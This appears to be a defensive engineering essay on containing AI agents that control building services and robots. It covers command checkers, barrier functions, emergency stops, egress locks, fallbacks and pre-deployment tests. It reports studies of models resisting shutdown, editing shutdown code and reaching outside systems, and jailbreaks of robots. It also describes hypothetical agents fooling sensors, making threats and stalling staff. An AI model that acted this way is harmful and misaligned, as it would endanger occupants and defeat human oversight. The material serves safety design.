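Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) show in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* why a filter that checks only the text of commands cannot work for many industrial commands. In their example, "set machine speed to 100 RPM" is safe when the light curtain, a row of beams that detects people, is clear, but dangerous when someone is standing in the beams.

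The proof is short. Take one command and two states of the machine, one in which the right answer is "allow" and one in which it is "deny". A filter that receives only the text has the same input both times. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, it is wrong in one of the two states. If it answers at random and says "allow" with probability q, it is right with probability q in the safe state and 1 − q in the dangerous one. The expected number of correct answers is

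q + (1 − q) = 1

out of two, whatever the value of q. A more capable model would do no better, because the missing information is not in the text.

Taukoor and colleagues tested this with 15 such pairs of cases, covering a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. They gave four language models the command alone, then added the safety rules, and finally added the state of the machine. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

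| Checker | Command only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Plain rule evaluator | Not tested | Not tested | 15 of 15 |

The three successes without machine state came from random variation between repeated answers. Ordinary accuracy scores would have hidden the problem. With text alone, Mistral Small refused every command and was right in 33 of 50 cases, while Mistral 7B allowed every command and was right in 17. Mistral Small scored almost twice as high only because most of the test cases were dangerous. A buyer should ask a vendor for results on pairs like these.

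The rule evaluator is an ordinary program that compares the machine's state with the rules. The same rules defined the correct answers, so its perfect score shows only that the rules and the state contain enough information to decide, not that the rules are right. The four models are small by current standards, and a larger one might well solve all 15 pairs once it has the state. Even then, the program would be the better choice for the final decision, because it gives the same answer every time and an engineer can read all of it.

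Commercial-style filters did no better on such commands. Llama Guard 3, a model that flags harmful text, let through all 28 commands that depended on interlocks. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of the 28, but also 26 of 49 commands labelled harmless. These filters can still help catch requests to bypass a protection; Granite Guardian flagged 85 of 87.

### The command checker, step by step

Suppose the laboratory's agent wants to save electricity and asks for 54 kW of cooling in the server room for the next ten minutes. The checker deals with the request as follows:

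1. It accepts the command only in a fixed form, with a device, a value and an end time. It ignores any explanation, so the agent cannot argue with it.
2. It confirms that the agent has permission to set this value on this device.
3. It compares the value with the fixed limits. The request is within the range of 50 to 70 kW, and ten minutes is not too long.
4. It reads the room's temperature from the sensors, never from the agent's message, and rejects any reading more than a few seconds old.
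5. It applies the rules that depend on that reading. At 22 °C, 54 kW is enough, but at 30 °C the rule below requires 57 kW.
6. It allows the command, raises the value to 57 kW, refuses the command or holds it for a person to decide.
7. It sends the result to the controller with the end time, and records the request, the readings and the decision.

If a command sets a quantity, such as cooling power, the checker can change it to a safer value. A command such as "start the saw" has no safer version, so the checker should refuse it while the guard is open.

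Conditions can change between the check and the action. For example, someone might open the guard half a second after the checker finds it closed. The controller should therefore test the most important conditions again immediately before it acts, and the interlock on the guard should keep working whatever the checker decides. Taukoor and colleagues call for both precautions.

The checker must run on its own computer, and the agent must not be able to change its rules or reach a controller by another route. If the checker stops working, the controllers return to the settings in the last column of the laboratory's table. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the cooling software in the Trane buildings similarly returned control to the building's ordinary program whenever it could find no safe action.

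Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can be enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Software can compare a plan with the user's wishes and the owner's policies before it knows anything about the building. It needs current sensor readings to decide whether the plan suits present conditions, and continuous measurements to keep a movement safe while it happens. If each of these three checks succeeds 99% of the time, all three succeed at least

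0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97,

or 97% of the time, even if their failures never coincide. The three checks cover different dangers, so a very good policy check doesn't make up for a poor check of the sensors.

### Rules for a changing environment

An engineer can write the server room's rules in an afternoon, but a robot that moves around an office constantly meets new objects and people, so an engineer can't write a specific rule for every situation in advance. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system that starts from general rules written by an engineer, such as not to harm anyone. A language model that never receives the user's messages applies these rules to the robot's current map and turns them into precise conditions, for instance that the robot must not drive to the spot where a person is standing. Ordinary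 software then compares the robot's plan with the conditions and replaces the plan if it breaks one.

In simulation, an attack that rewrote harmful requests until the robot's model accepted them succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The requests included blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto someone. With RoboGuard in place, the robot still completed every safe task. On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of attack always succeeded without RoboGuard and never with it. Because those trials covered only 35 harmful requests, the true success rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 10%.

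Attackers who could inspect RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 66% chance of at least one success. Having the language model reason step by step cut the success rate of attacks from 12.8% to 4.3% in one set of tests. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always enforces the conditions it receives, so the failures came from conditions that the language model had left out, such as one that treats a hammer as a possible weapon.

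Other designs also use one model to check another. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes a system in which a second language model adds safety checks to a robot's plan and a third scores the result. If all three are versions of the same model, one misleading message might deceive them all (a common-cause failure). Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different models, but note that these still share much of their training data. They also suggest checking the robot's movement against a separate model of its physics. For a building, a language model can safely help draft the checker's rules if an engineer reviews them before use.

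ADMITBench applies a similar approach to testing. It converts a model's recommendation for an industrial plant into a structured record and applies five tests. The record must be complete and rest on valid evidence, and the recommended action must address the hazard, stay within the model's authority and the plant's procedures, and have acceptable physical consequences. A recommendation that fails any test receives no score, so a clear explanation or a large energy saving can't compensate for a dangerous action. Checking a reading, waiting and calling a person count as valid actions, and in one distillation column case, calling a person is the only right answer.

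The first release covers only that column and a chemical reactor. Misra and colleagues have not yet published results for any model, so ADMITBench gives an owner a useful list of questions but no evidence yet about which agent to buy.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers have long needed ways to use advanced controllers that nobody can fully verify. One solution, the Simplex architecture, pairs such a controller with a simple, verified one. A trusted decision module lets the advanced controller act only while the simple one could still take over in time. Misra and colleagues note that a later version, Black-Box Simplex, works even when nobody can inspect the advanced controller, which is usually the case with a language model.

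In the server room, the simple controller would turn the cooling up to its full 70 kW. Suppose the decision module checks the temperature every 10 seconds, and full cooling takes another 60 seconds to start. If the agent could switch the cooling off, the room might warm by 10 °C a minute, or 11.7 °C in those 70 seconds. To keep the room below 35 °C, the simple controller would have to take over at about 23 °C, only one degree above normal, so the agent would rarely control the cooling.

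The 50 kW minimum for cooling in the laboratory's table solves this. The servers release 60 kW, so at most 10 kW stays in the room and warms the air by 1.7 °C a minute. In 70 seconds the room warms by 1.9 °C, so the simple controller can wait until 33 °C to intervene. The fixed limit on the agent's commands therefore lets the agent operate over a wider range of temperatures.

### Slowing down near a limit

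A control barrier function corrects a command as little as possible instead of replacing the controller. The designer chooses a quantity h(x) that depends on the state x of the equipment and is positive or zero whenever the equipment is safe. For the server room with a limit of 35 °C, h is the remaining margin:

h = 35 − T,

where T is the room's temperature. The checker then allows only commands that satisfy

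dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a constant that the designer chooses. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it is allowed to shrink. If it shrinks as fast as the rule allows, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. A room that starts below 35 °C therefore stays below it.

Because h falls as T rises, the rule is the same as

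dT/dt ≤ α(35 − T).

With α = 0.1 per minute, the room may warm by at most 0.5 °C a minute at 30 °C and 0.1 °C a minute at 34 °C. To apply this limit to the agent's commands, the checker needs a model of how cooling affects the temperature. When cooling removes q kW, the air warms by (60 − q)/6 °C a minute, if we again ignore the heat that the walls and cabinets absorb.

| Room temperature | Fastest warming allowed, per minute | Least cooling power |
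|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | 1.3 °C | 52.2 kW |
| 30 °C | 0.5 °C | 57 kW |
| 34 °C | 0.1 °C | 59.4 kW |
| 35 °C | 0 °C | 60 kW |

This rule raised the agent's 54 kW to 57 kW in the checker's example. In practice, the owner should set the checker's limit at perhaps 32 °C so that a small measuring error doesn't trip the separate thermostat and switch off the servers.

The checker has to recalculate the minimum often because the room can warm between calculations. If it did so every 15 minutes, a room at 30 °C warming by 0.5 °C a minute could reach 37.5 °C before the next calculation. At five-minute intervals, like those in Google's data centres, the room would reach only 32.5 °C.

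### Where checkers fail

The barrier rule works only if its description of the room is accurate. Suppose the owner adds servers that release another 12 kW, and nobody updates the checker. At 30 °C it still accepts 57 kW of cooling, but the room now warms by 2.5 °C a minute instead of 0.5, and could reach 35 °C in two minutes. Measuring the servers' electricity use would correct the estimate, but the new load of 72 kW also exceeds the 70 kW that the cooling can remove, so no permitted command can keep the room below the limit. Bensalem and colleagues warn that the guarantees of barrier functions weaken when their assumptions about the environment stop being true. An agent that also scheduled computing jobs could deliberately make those assumptions false.

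RoboGuard has the same weakness, since it cannot protect a person who is missing from the robot's map. In one trial, the map started empty, and RoboGuard had no rule against a collision until the robot discovered someone.

False sensor readings can also defeat a good rule. If the server room's sensor reads 5 °C too low, the checker actually enforces a limit of 40 °C instead of 35 °C. A room at 30 °C could then pass 35 °C in about seven minutes while the checker recorded a normal temperature. The agent might not need to tamper with the sensor if it could direct cold air onto it, because the sensor would then correctly measure air that was cooler than the rest of the room. Two sensors in different places help if the checker uses the higher reading, but the interlock's own thermostat is better protection because it cuts the servers' power at 35 °C regardless of the checker's output.

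Permitted commands can also add up to a harmful sequence. A 15-minute limit on stopping the ventilation does little if the agent can repeat the command a minute later, so the laboratory's limit applies over any two-hour period. Running the extract fans hard and turning down the supply fans might each be acceptable, but together they could hold a door shut. A rule on the pressure difference across the door covers every sequence that would produce this effect, including ones nobody has imagined. Because some effects appear slowly, ADMITBench fixes in advance how long a period a simulation must cover, so that the model under test cannot choose one that ends before the harm begins.

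Each building's checker also has no information about the other buildings. If the company with 500 buildings let its agents switch 100 kW of equipment in each, one planted message could make them switch a total of 50 MW at once, enough to cause problems on a local electricity grid. Each command would still be within its limits. A random delay of up to half an hour in each building's checker would spread the change out.

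A checker finds harm by omission the hardest to prevent, because it examines commands and an agent can do harm by sending none. The default settings deal with this for heating, cooling and fans, but they don't help with duties that need judgment, such as ordering heating oil or noticing that a pump is getting louder. An agent could let the oil tank run dry in January without breaking a rule. The owner should list the agent's duties as well as its commands, and give each duty a simple alarm that reaches a person directly, such as a float switch in the tank that lights a lamp in the caretaker's office while two weeks of oil remain.

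## Stopping the agent and running without it

At some point someone will want to switch the agent off completely, perhaps because it has sent a threat, is behaving strangely or has lost its connection to its vendor's servers. The agent can use this as leverage only if switching it off would deprive people of something they need. The owner therefore has to provide a stop that works whatever the agent does, and a way to keep the heat, air and doors working afterwards.

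### What an emergency stop does

The red button on a yellow background found on most factory machines follows ISO 13850, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. One push must be enough to stop the machine. The button then stays in until someone releases it by hand, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

A second standard, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories. In Schneider Electric's summary, category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately and lets the machine coast to rest. Category 1 brakes the machine first and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brakes the machine but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, according to the guide *Stop Categories*. A saw blade that would coast for 20 seconds needs category 1, while a conveyor belt that stops almost at once can use category 0. A vertical arm may fall when it loses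 power, so it also needs a mechanical brake.

In a typical emergency-stop circuit, current flows through closed contacts in the button and holds a safety relay on. Pressing the button breaks the current, the relay switches off, and two contactors disconnect the motors. A cut wire has the same effect, so the most likely fault stops the machine instead of disabling the button. None of this requires a program to run. In the robot-dog experiment, by contrast, the shutdown button relied on code that the model could edit. A button that depends on the agent's computer would also fail in a more ordinary case, when that computer crashes.

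Many modern motors get their power through an electronic drive, which can do the contactors' job. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* match two drive functions to the categories. Safe torque off, which removes the power a motor needs to turn, corresponds to category 0. SS1-t, which waits for a fixed time before removing that power, corresponds to category 1. The fixed delay limits how much further a hostile agent could move the equipment. If the agent kept a robot arm moving at its top speed of 1 m/s through a half-second delay, the arm would travel another half a metre before it lost power.

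### Industrial robots

The February 2025 edition of ISO 10218, ISO's main standard for industrial robots, adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the European Union listed the standard on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

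The new edition gives most safety functions their own default grade. An emergency stop is mandatory and needs at least SIL 1 by default. A protective stop, which a device such as a light curtain triggers when someone comes too close, needs SIL 2. A robot must also have a reduced-speed function that keeps it to 250 mm/s or less. If a person takes one second to react and hit the button, a robot moves 25 cm at that speed, compared with 2 m at 2 m/s.

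Emergency stops get the lower grade because they are a backup. The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls them a "complementary protective measure", not a primary means of reducing risk. That makes sense when guards and light curtains prevent nearly all injuries from dangerous movements. But an agent might do harm that they don't prevent, such as having the robot push over a shelf from inside its permitted area, and then the emergency stop is a bystander's only protection.

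At the highest failure rate that SIL 1 allows, 10⁻⁵ an hour, and with one test a year, the chance that the button doesn't work is

10⁻⁵ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.044,

or about one press in 23, if nothing else reveals the fault. At the highest rate for SIL 2 it is one in 230. ISO 10218 lets a designer depart from the default after a fuller risk assessment, and the owner of an agent-controlled robot should use that option to ask for SIL 2. Pressing the button every month instead of every year is cheaper and reduces the risk by a factor of 12.

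The standard also introduces a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift. This stop must not cause the robot to drop its load. IBF Solutions explains that having a normal stop should discourage people from using the emergency stop routinely. It also lets staff get used to stopping an agent's robot when nothing is wrong.

### Stopping the agent is a different job

An emergency stop halts the machine but leaves the agent running. The agent can still write to people, and it can send the machine new commands once somebody resets the button. Shutting down the agent's program stops the agent, but a valve may stay where the last command put it. The program may also run in a vendor's data centre that a night guard can't reach, or in many copies that people in a cold building don't have time to find and end one by one. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, told Reuters about an incident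 in July 2026 in which roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

Disconnecting the equipment is quicker. In the laboratory, a key switch in the cable between the command checker and the building controls would cut off every copy of the agent at once, even if someone had tampered with the checker. The controllers would stop receiving commands and return to their default settings, so the fume-cupboard fans would keep running and the offices would stay at 21 °C. The switch should look nothing like an emergency stop, because someone whose sleeve is caught in a machine might reach for it, and it would not stop the machine.

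The remaining steps can wait a few minutes. Someone blocks the agent's email and other accounts so that it can't send threats or work orders, cancels its credentials, and saves the logs before anyone restarts it. Only a person at the switch should be able to reconnect it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to agree with vendors on when an AI feature can be disabled, and to keep control of that decision. They also advise including plans for bypassing or replacing the AI in the site's ordinary incident procedures.

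### Models that agree to be switched off

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure even if it completes the task. The company asked for public comments over six weeks and then plans to train its models on the code.

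Such training would be useful in a building. Unlike a switch, a cooperative agent can finish a valve movement, report which jobs are half done and hand over its readings. But developers can't yet guarantee the result. Anthropic concedes that training is difficult and that its Claude models might not always behave as the constitution it wrote for them describes. In Palisade Research's tests, Grok 4 usually resisted shutdown even when told to allow it.

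An agent that always accepts shutdown will also accept it from an attacker with a stolen login, who could leave a care home without its heating control on a freezing night. A building that runs well without the agent is protected against both this attack and an agent that refuses to stop. Training the agent makes shutdown and handover smoother, but the hardware has to work without relying on that training.

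### When stopping is dangerous

A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints. Machines like this collapse when they lose power, as AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) points out, so a category 0 stop creates a new hazard. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at

√(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s,

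or about 25 km/h. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and land more slowly, but people should still stay at least its own height away.

A category 1 stop, in which the robot kneels or sits down before losing power, is usually better. If kneeling takes three seconds, the robot can still do harm during that time, and a program separate from the agent must keep it balanced. China's first national standards for humanoid robots, due to take effect on 1 April 2027, require a robot to recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A language model is far too slow for this, so the balance program already has to be separate, and the designer only has to make sure it keeps running when the agent stops.

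An agent could also make stopping the robot dangerous by standing it over someone in bed or holding a heavy load above a person. Operators would be afraid to press the stop button in case the robot fell or dropped the load. The robot's own controller should prevent it from lifting loads near people or standing close enough to fall on them, whatever the agent requests.

The standards for such robots are unfinished. Prather reports in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that a study group of the engineering association IEEE found gaps in ISO 10218's coverage of humanoids and called for new tests of stability and falling. ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to Serbia's national standards institute, and has since become a committee draft, which national bodies can still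 change. ISO says the standard covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so even after publication it will be little help to a care home that buys a walking robot.

Fume cupboards also have to stay powered, but the laboratory can reduce how much it depends on them. Suppose a night worker uses acetone, a common solvent, in a room of 200 cubic metres. The American workplace-health institute NIOSH treats 2,500 parts per million of acetone in air as immediately dangerous. In this room, that is half a cubic metre of vapour, or about 1.5 litres of liquid. If the laboratory allows only a quarter of a litre out of the cupboard store at night, the average concentration will stay below a sixth of that level even if every fan stops and all the liquid evaporates. The concentration right beside a spill could still be much higher, so the laboratory still needs the airflow alarm.

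Nobody can reduce the need for life support in this way. A patient on a ventilator may suffer brain damage within minutes of losing air, so hospitals keep a separate bag at the bedside that a nurse can squeeze by hand to fill the patient's lungs without the ventilator. An agent should never hold the only control over life-support equipment.

### What takes over

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that any process under AI control be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. They also recommend switching back automatically when the AI's output falls below a set standard. The designer has to choose what happens to each piece of equipment when control switches.

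| Option | Where it suits | How it can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple automatic control takes over | Services that people need all the time | It shares a sensor or power supply with the agent | Heating held at 21 °C |
| Hold the last setting | Slow equipment with no harmful settings | The setting was right only for a few minutes | Window blinds |
| Controlled shutdown, then power off | Machines that must brake, kneel or put down a load | The harm comes before the shutdown ends | Walking robot |
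| Power off immediately | Machines that are safe at rest | Something falls, or someone needed the service | Conveyor belt |

For most building services, the best fallback when the agent stops is a simple automatic controller, with manual control behind it in case that controller fails too. Holding the agent's last setting needs no extra controller, but it can cause a failure if that setting was meant to be temporary. In the server room, the agent may have set the cooling to 54 kW for ten minutes while the servers gave off 60 kW, which was acceptable at 22 °C. If the agent then disappeared and the cooling stayed at 54 kW, the room could warm by 1 °C a minute and trip the 35 °C thermostat 13 minutes later, switching off every server. A simple controller that holds the room at 22 °C would prevent this.

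### Doors that open from the inside

An agent that can keep people in a room has leverage over them even if every other service works. Building codes removed most of this leverage long ago so that people could escape fires. The International Building Code (IBC), a model code that American states and cities adopt with their own changes, requires exit doors to open from the inside "without the use of a key or special knowledge or effort". iDigHardware's *2021 IBC Key Operated Locks* (2021) reproduces the text, which also requires a single motion to release all the latches and locks. The code makes an exception for prisons.

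The simplest way to comply is a lock whose electrical part controls only entry. People need a card to get in, but an ordinary handle on the inside pulls back the latch mechanically. iDigHardware's *decoded fire protection system requirements for special locking arrangements* (2026) notes that the code doesn't require the building to have a fire alarm for this type of lock, because the electrical system doesn't affect anyone leaving. For the same reason, people could still leave if the computer failed or an agent controlled the card reader.

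Magnetic locks are riskier. A magnet holds the door shut as long as current flows, so people can leave only if something interrupts the current. The code therefore requires several independent ways to do it:

- Where the release is in the door's own handle or bar, operating it must cut the lock's power directly. The release has to work with one hand, and its use has to be obvious in any lighting, according to the code text in iDigHardware's *2021 IBC Electromagnetic Locks* (2022).
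- Where a sensor detects someone approaching, its wiring must physically interrupt the lock's power, as Security Sales & Integration's *Assuring a Ready and Rapid Means of Egress* explains. New York City's code, published by American Legal Publishing, also requires the door to unlock if the sensor itself loses power.
- A door with a sensor needs a manual release as well, 40 to 48 inches (about 1 to 1.2 metres) above the floor. The lock dealer American Locksets adds that it must be within five feet of the door and carry the words "PUSH TO EXIT".
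- The fire alarm must release the lock, and so must a power cut.

The first draft of the laboratory's server room design broke these rules, and the new inside handle corrects that. The owner should check any magnetic locks elsewhere in the building by following the wire from the exit button. If the wire goes to a computer before the lock's power supply, the agent may be able to ignore the button.

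This makes the server room less secure, because staff can't hold a thief there until the police arrive and an employee can walk out with a disk drive at any hour. Magnetic locks that release on a fire alarm also open from the outside, so an intruder could set off the alarm to get in. One compromise is a door that sounds an alarm when someone pushes it and opens 15 seconds later. The Construction Specifier's *Code requirements for doors with access control* notes that the code allows this only in certain kinds of building. It would be a poor choice for a room that can fill with gas, since the delay depends on electronics that the handle was meant to eliminate. An alarm on the server-room door, a camera outside and encrypted drives would recover most of the lost security.

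Some care home residents with dementia would be in danger if they wandered out, so the code allows care homes to have doors that residents can't open. The International Code Council, which writes the IBC, limits these locks to places with a clinical need for them and requires them to release when the sprinklers or smoke detectors operate or the power fails. At all other times, whoever controls the locks can keep residents inside, so the agent should have no connection to these doors, and staff on every shift should carry a key.

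All these rules are about getting out, so they don't help a caretaker who has to get into the boiler room. That door needs a mechanical lock and a key in a place that at least two people know. Staircase doors can also be a problem. The American fire code NFPA 101 requires doors off a staircase serving more than four storeys to let people back in, or to unlock on a fire alarm. The laboratory has only three storeys, so this rule doesn't apply, and a guard who took the stairs to the fan controls might find the door to every floor locked.

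### Running the equipment by hand

Many pumps and fans have a switch marked hand, off and auto. In auto the motor follows the controller, and in hand it runs regardless of the controller. The switch is an excellent fallback if it physically changes the motor's circuit. On some newer drives, hand is only a software setting, and a network command may be able to cancel it. Whoever uses the switch also needs a gauge or thermometer beside it whose reading doesn't go through the building management system. The boiler's cut-out must keep working in the hand position.

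Spare equipment needs to be checked separately. Suppose the care home plans to bring residents into one lounge and keeps three 2 kW electric heaters to heat it. The lounge loses 6 kW of heat on a January night, so it needs all three. At 230 volts each heater draws nearly 9 amps, so two would overload a 16-amp circuit. Each heater therefore needs its own circuit, with a breaker that the agent can't open.

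The staff's skill is the hardest part to maintain. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and suggest training them to check its output with their own senses and with separate instruments. An owner can also run the building without the agent for one day a month. The daily switching in DeepMind's trial with Trane also kept the old rules in working order. If the agent saves 10% of the heating bill, a day without it each month gives up savings of about a third of one per cent of the bill.

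### The 737 MAX trim wheel

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show that an override can exist and still fail. The aircraft's software could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused the software to do this repeatedly. Pilots could switch off the stabiliser's electric motor and move the stabiliser by hand, using a wheel beside their seats.

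The override had worked on the flight before the first crash, when another Lion Air crew met the same fault, switched off the motor and trimmed the aircraft by hand all the way to Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also switched off the motor, but by then the stabiliser was far out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast. The air pressed so hard on the tail that the first officer could not turn the trim wheel. About two and a half minutes after switching off the motor, the crew appear to have switched it back on. The software pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

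American investigators argued that the crew should have reduced engine power, and a lower speed would have made the wheel easier to turn. Manuals for early 737s also described a way to relieve the load on the tail by letting the nose drop briefly while turning the wheel, but later manuals left it out. Both points are fair, but they would not reassure an owner whose night nurse has to operate a boiler alone, because the fault had created the conditions in which the override was hardest to use, and the pilots had never practised in those conditions.

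A building can have the same weakness. If an agent runs a heating pump at full power against a closed gate valve, the pressure difference might reach 1 bar. On a valve 10 cm across, that presses the disc against its seat with nearly 800 newtons, about the weight of 80 kg. A caretaker who opened the valve easily in summer, when the pump was off, may not be able to move it. The caretaker should therefore disconnect the agent, then stop the pump, before opening the valve. The owner should test every manual control with the equipment in the worst state the agent could leave it in, and with the weakest person who might have to use that control.

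### A time budget for the heating

A fallback works only if people can notice the problem, reach the control and take over, and the equipment can respond, all before the harm occurs.

Take the care home on a night when it is −5 °C outside, and suppose the owner regards 18 °C as the lowest safe temperature for frail residents. After the boiler stops, the difference between inside and outside shrinks exponentially. If the building has a time constant of 40 hours, the bedrooms go from 21 °C to 18 °C in

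40 × ln(26/23) ≈ 4.9 hours.

An agent could shorten this without breaking any rule, by first lowering the setpoint to the permitted minimum of 19 °C. The time is then only

40 × ln(24/23) ≈ 1.7 hours,

or 102 minutes. This is the figure to plan with. The owner is choosing between two alarms, both beyond the agent's reach: a thermostat in a bedroom that rings at 18.5 °C, and one on the boiler's hot-water pipe that rings about ten minutes after the boiler stops. Either the night nurse or a technician who lives an hour away could respond.

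| Minutes | Bedroom alarm, technician | Bedroom alarm, nurse | Pipe alarm, technician | Pipe alarm, nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 51 | 51 | 10 | 10 |
| Reach the boiler | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Switch to hand and relight | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Radiators warm up | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 146 | 96 | 105 | 55 |
| Margin before 18 °C | −44 | 6 | −3 | 47 |

Only the last column leaves a comfortable margin. The technician arrives too late with either alarm. With the bedroom alarm, the nurse has six minutes to spare, but a jammed lock or a resident's fall would use them up. A $50 thermostat on a pipe and an afternoon's training help more here than a faster call-out contract. With the laboratory's fume cupboards, harm can come within minutes. Nobody could reliably notice a failure, walk to the fans and start them in that time, so the spare fan has to start automatically.

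The agent can also use up the 47-minute margin by wasting people's time. It might tell the nurse that the boiler is restarting, or start a long negotiation about the remote account it wants. Five messages that each take three minutes to read and answer would use up about a third of the margin. The card beside the boiler should tell the nurse to turn the key switch and start the burner first, and to read the messages once the radiators are warm.

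## Testing the separation and keeping it intact

The care home's drawings may show the boiler pipe's alarm as out of the agent's reach, but the electrician may have saved cable by connecting it through the building management system, where the agent can reach it. Somebody therefore has to check and approve the finished building before the agent takes over, and again when anything important changes. This person might be the owner's engineer or an insurer's inspector, but should not work for the company that sells the agent.

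### Four tests before the agent starts

The approver should settle the pass marks in advance and then watch four tests:

1. Trace every path from the agent to each actuator.
2. Trip each interlock while a computer commands the opposite.
3. Disconnect the agent and run the building without it.
4. Replace the agent with a hostile one, in a simulator or on isolated equipment.

To trace the paths, an engineer starts at each valve, motor and lock and follows its wires back to everything that can operate it. Drawings tend to miss paths that nobody planned, such as the boiler maker's phone app or a wireless adapter an installer left behind. The engineer therefore turns the key switch that disconnects the agent, then asks everyone with an app, a laptop or a remote login to try to operate the equipment. If a valve moves, the drawing is incomplete. The engineer should also log in at the agent's computer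 with the agent's account and try to contact every device in the building, and only the command checker should respond.

An agent can get around some separations by asking a person to act for it. To test this, the engineer can, with a manager's knowledge, send the caretaker a plausible work order from the agent's account asking for a smoke detector bypass. The installation fails the test if the caretaker reaches for the bypass key before anyone has looked at the detector. A colleague should stand at the panel to stop a real bypass.

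A short script is better than the agent for testing the interlocks, because the agent might decline to overheat a boiler even in a test. The engineer runs the script from a laptop connected behind the command checker, which could otherwise block the commands and leave the interlock untested. The script commands the burner to full power every second while a technician warms the temperature switch in a hot bath. The burner has to go out and stay out until someone presses the reset button beside it. If there are two channels, the technician tests each one alone, since a working channel would hide a dead one. In the server room, the technician warms the thermostat with hot air and times the response. The design allowed 30 seconds, and every further 10 seconds could raise the temperature by 1.7 °C.

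A drill in which staff run the building without the agent should last at least a full day and night in cold weather, with the usual night shift. Engineers should stand by with spare heaters but not help. In the care home, the nurse's plan takes 55 of the 102 minutes available. If it takes 75 minutes in the drill, the margin falls from 47 minutes to 27, and the owner needs to find out why it took 20 minutes longer. A drill in July can't show how fast the radiators warm a cold building, so an installation that opens in summer needs another drill in January.

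The hostile test connects the real command checker and controllers to a simulated building. The hostile agent gets the normal agent's passwords, drawings and maintenance calendar, and is told to injure someone or make a threat credible. The test equipment must have no internet connection, and someone should verify this, because Claude models have reached real outside systems from exercises that were supposed to be offline.

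The installation passes only if temperatures, oxygen levels and the force needed to open each door stay within their limits. A model that refuses to attack doesn't test the installation, so the team should also use other models, a human expert and a program that tries commands at random. Checking only for forbidden commands can miss harmful actions. In the lunar habitat, Habdank defined a shutdown as switching off any of three units. One Grok 4.6 agent left all three running but turned off the ventilation between compartments, and carbon dioxide rose to four times the highest level in any episode without an attack. Nobody died, and Habdank noticed the problem only because the analysis also covered air quality.

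A simulator includes only the physics built into it. If the laboratory's simulator omits air pressure, no simulated attack will reveal that the fans can hold a door shut. This is one reason to trip the interlocks on real equipment as well. If the hostile agent breaks a limit, the owner should change the equipment, because adding an instruction to the normal agent would not restrain a hostile one.

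### What a clean record proves

A vendor might offer a long record of good behaviour and suggest that the owner save money on interlocks. Suppose an agent does something harmful in a fraction p of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

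(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. To claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the vendor therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Published studies of agents are much smaller. The table uses the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for six trials.

| Trials without a failure | Number | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 under attack through the peer channel (Habdank) | 6 | 39% |
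| Lunar habitat without an attack, several models (Habdank) | 38 | 8% |
| o4-mini with clearer shutdown instructions (BlueDot) | 100 | 3% |
| o3 with clearer shutdown instructions (Google DeepMind) | 500 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the clearest instructions (Google DeepMind) | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Needed to claim one in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Small tests also let bad agents through. An agent that fails in 1% of trials has an 82% chance of passing 20 in a row and a 37% chance of passing 100.

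A vendor could run 3,000 trials in five hours on a hundred computers if each simulated night takes ten minutes. But even one failure in 1,000 may be too many, because the company that replaces agents 6,000 times a year could still have six incidents annually. Showing that the company should expect no more than one incident in ten years would take 180,000 clean trials, and the count would start again with each new model version.

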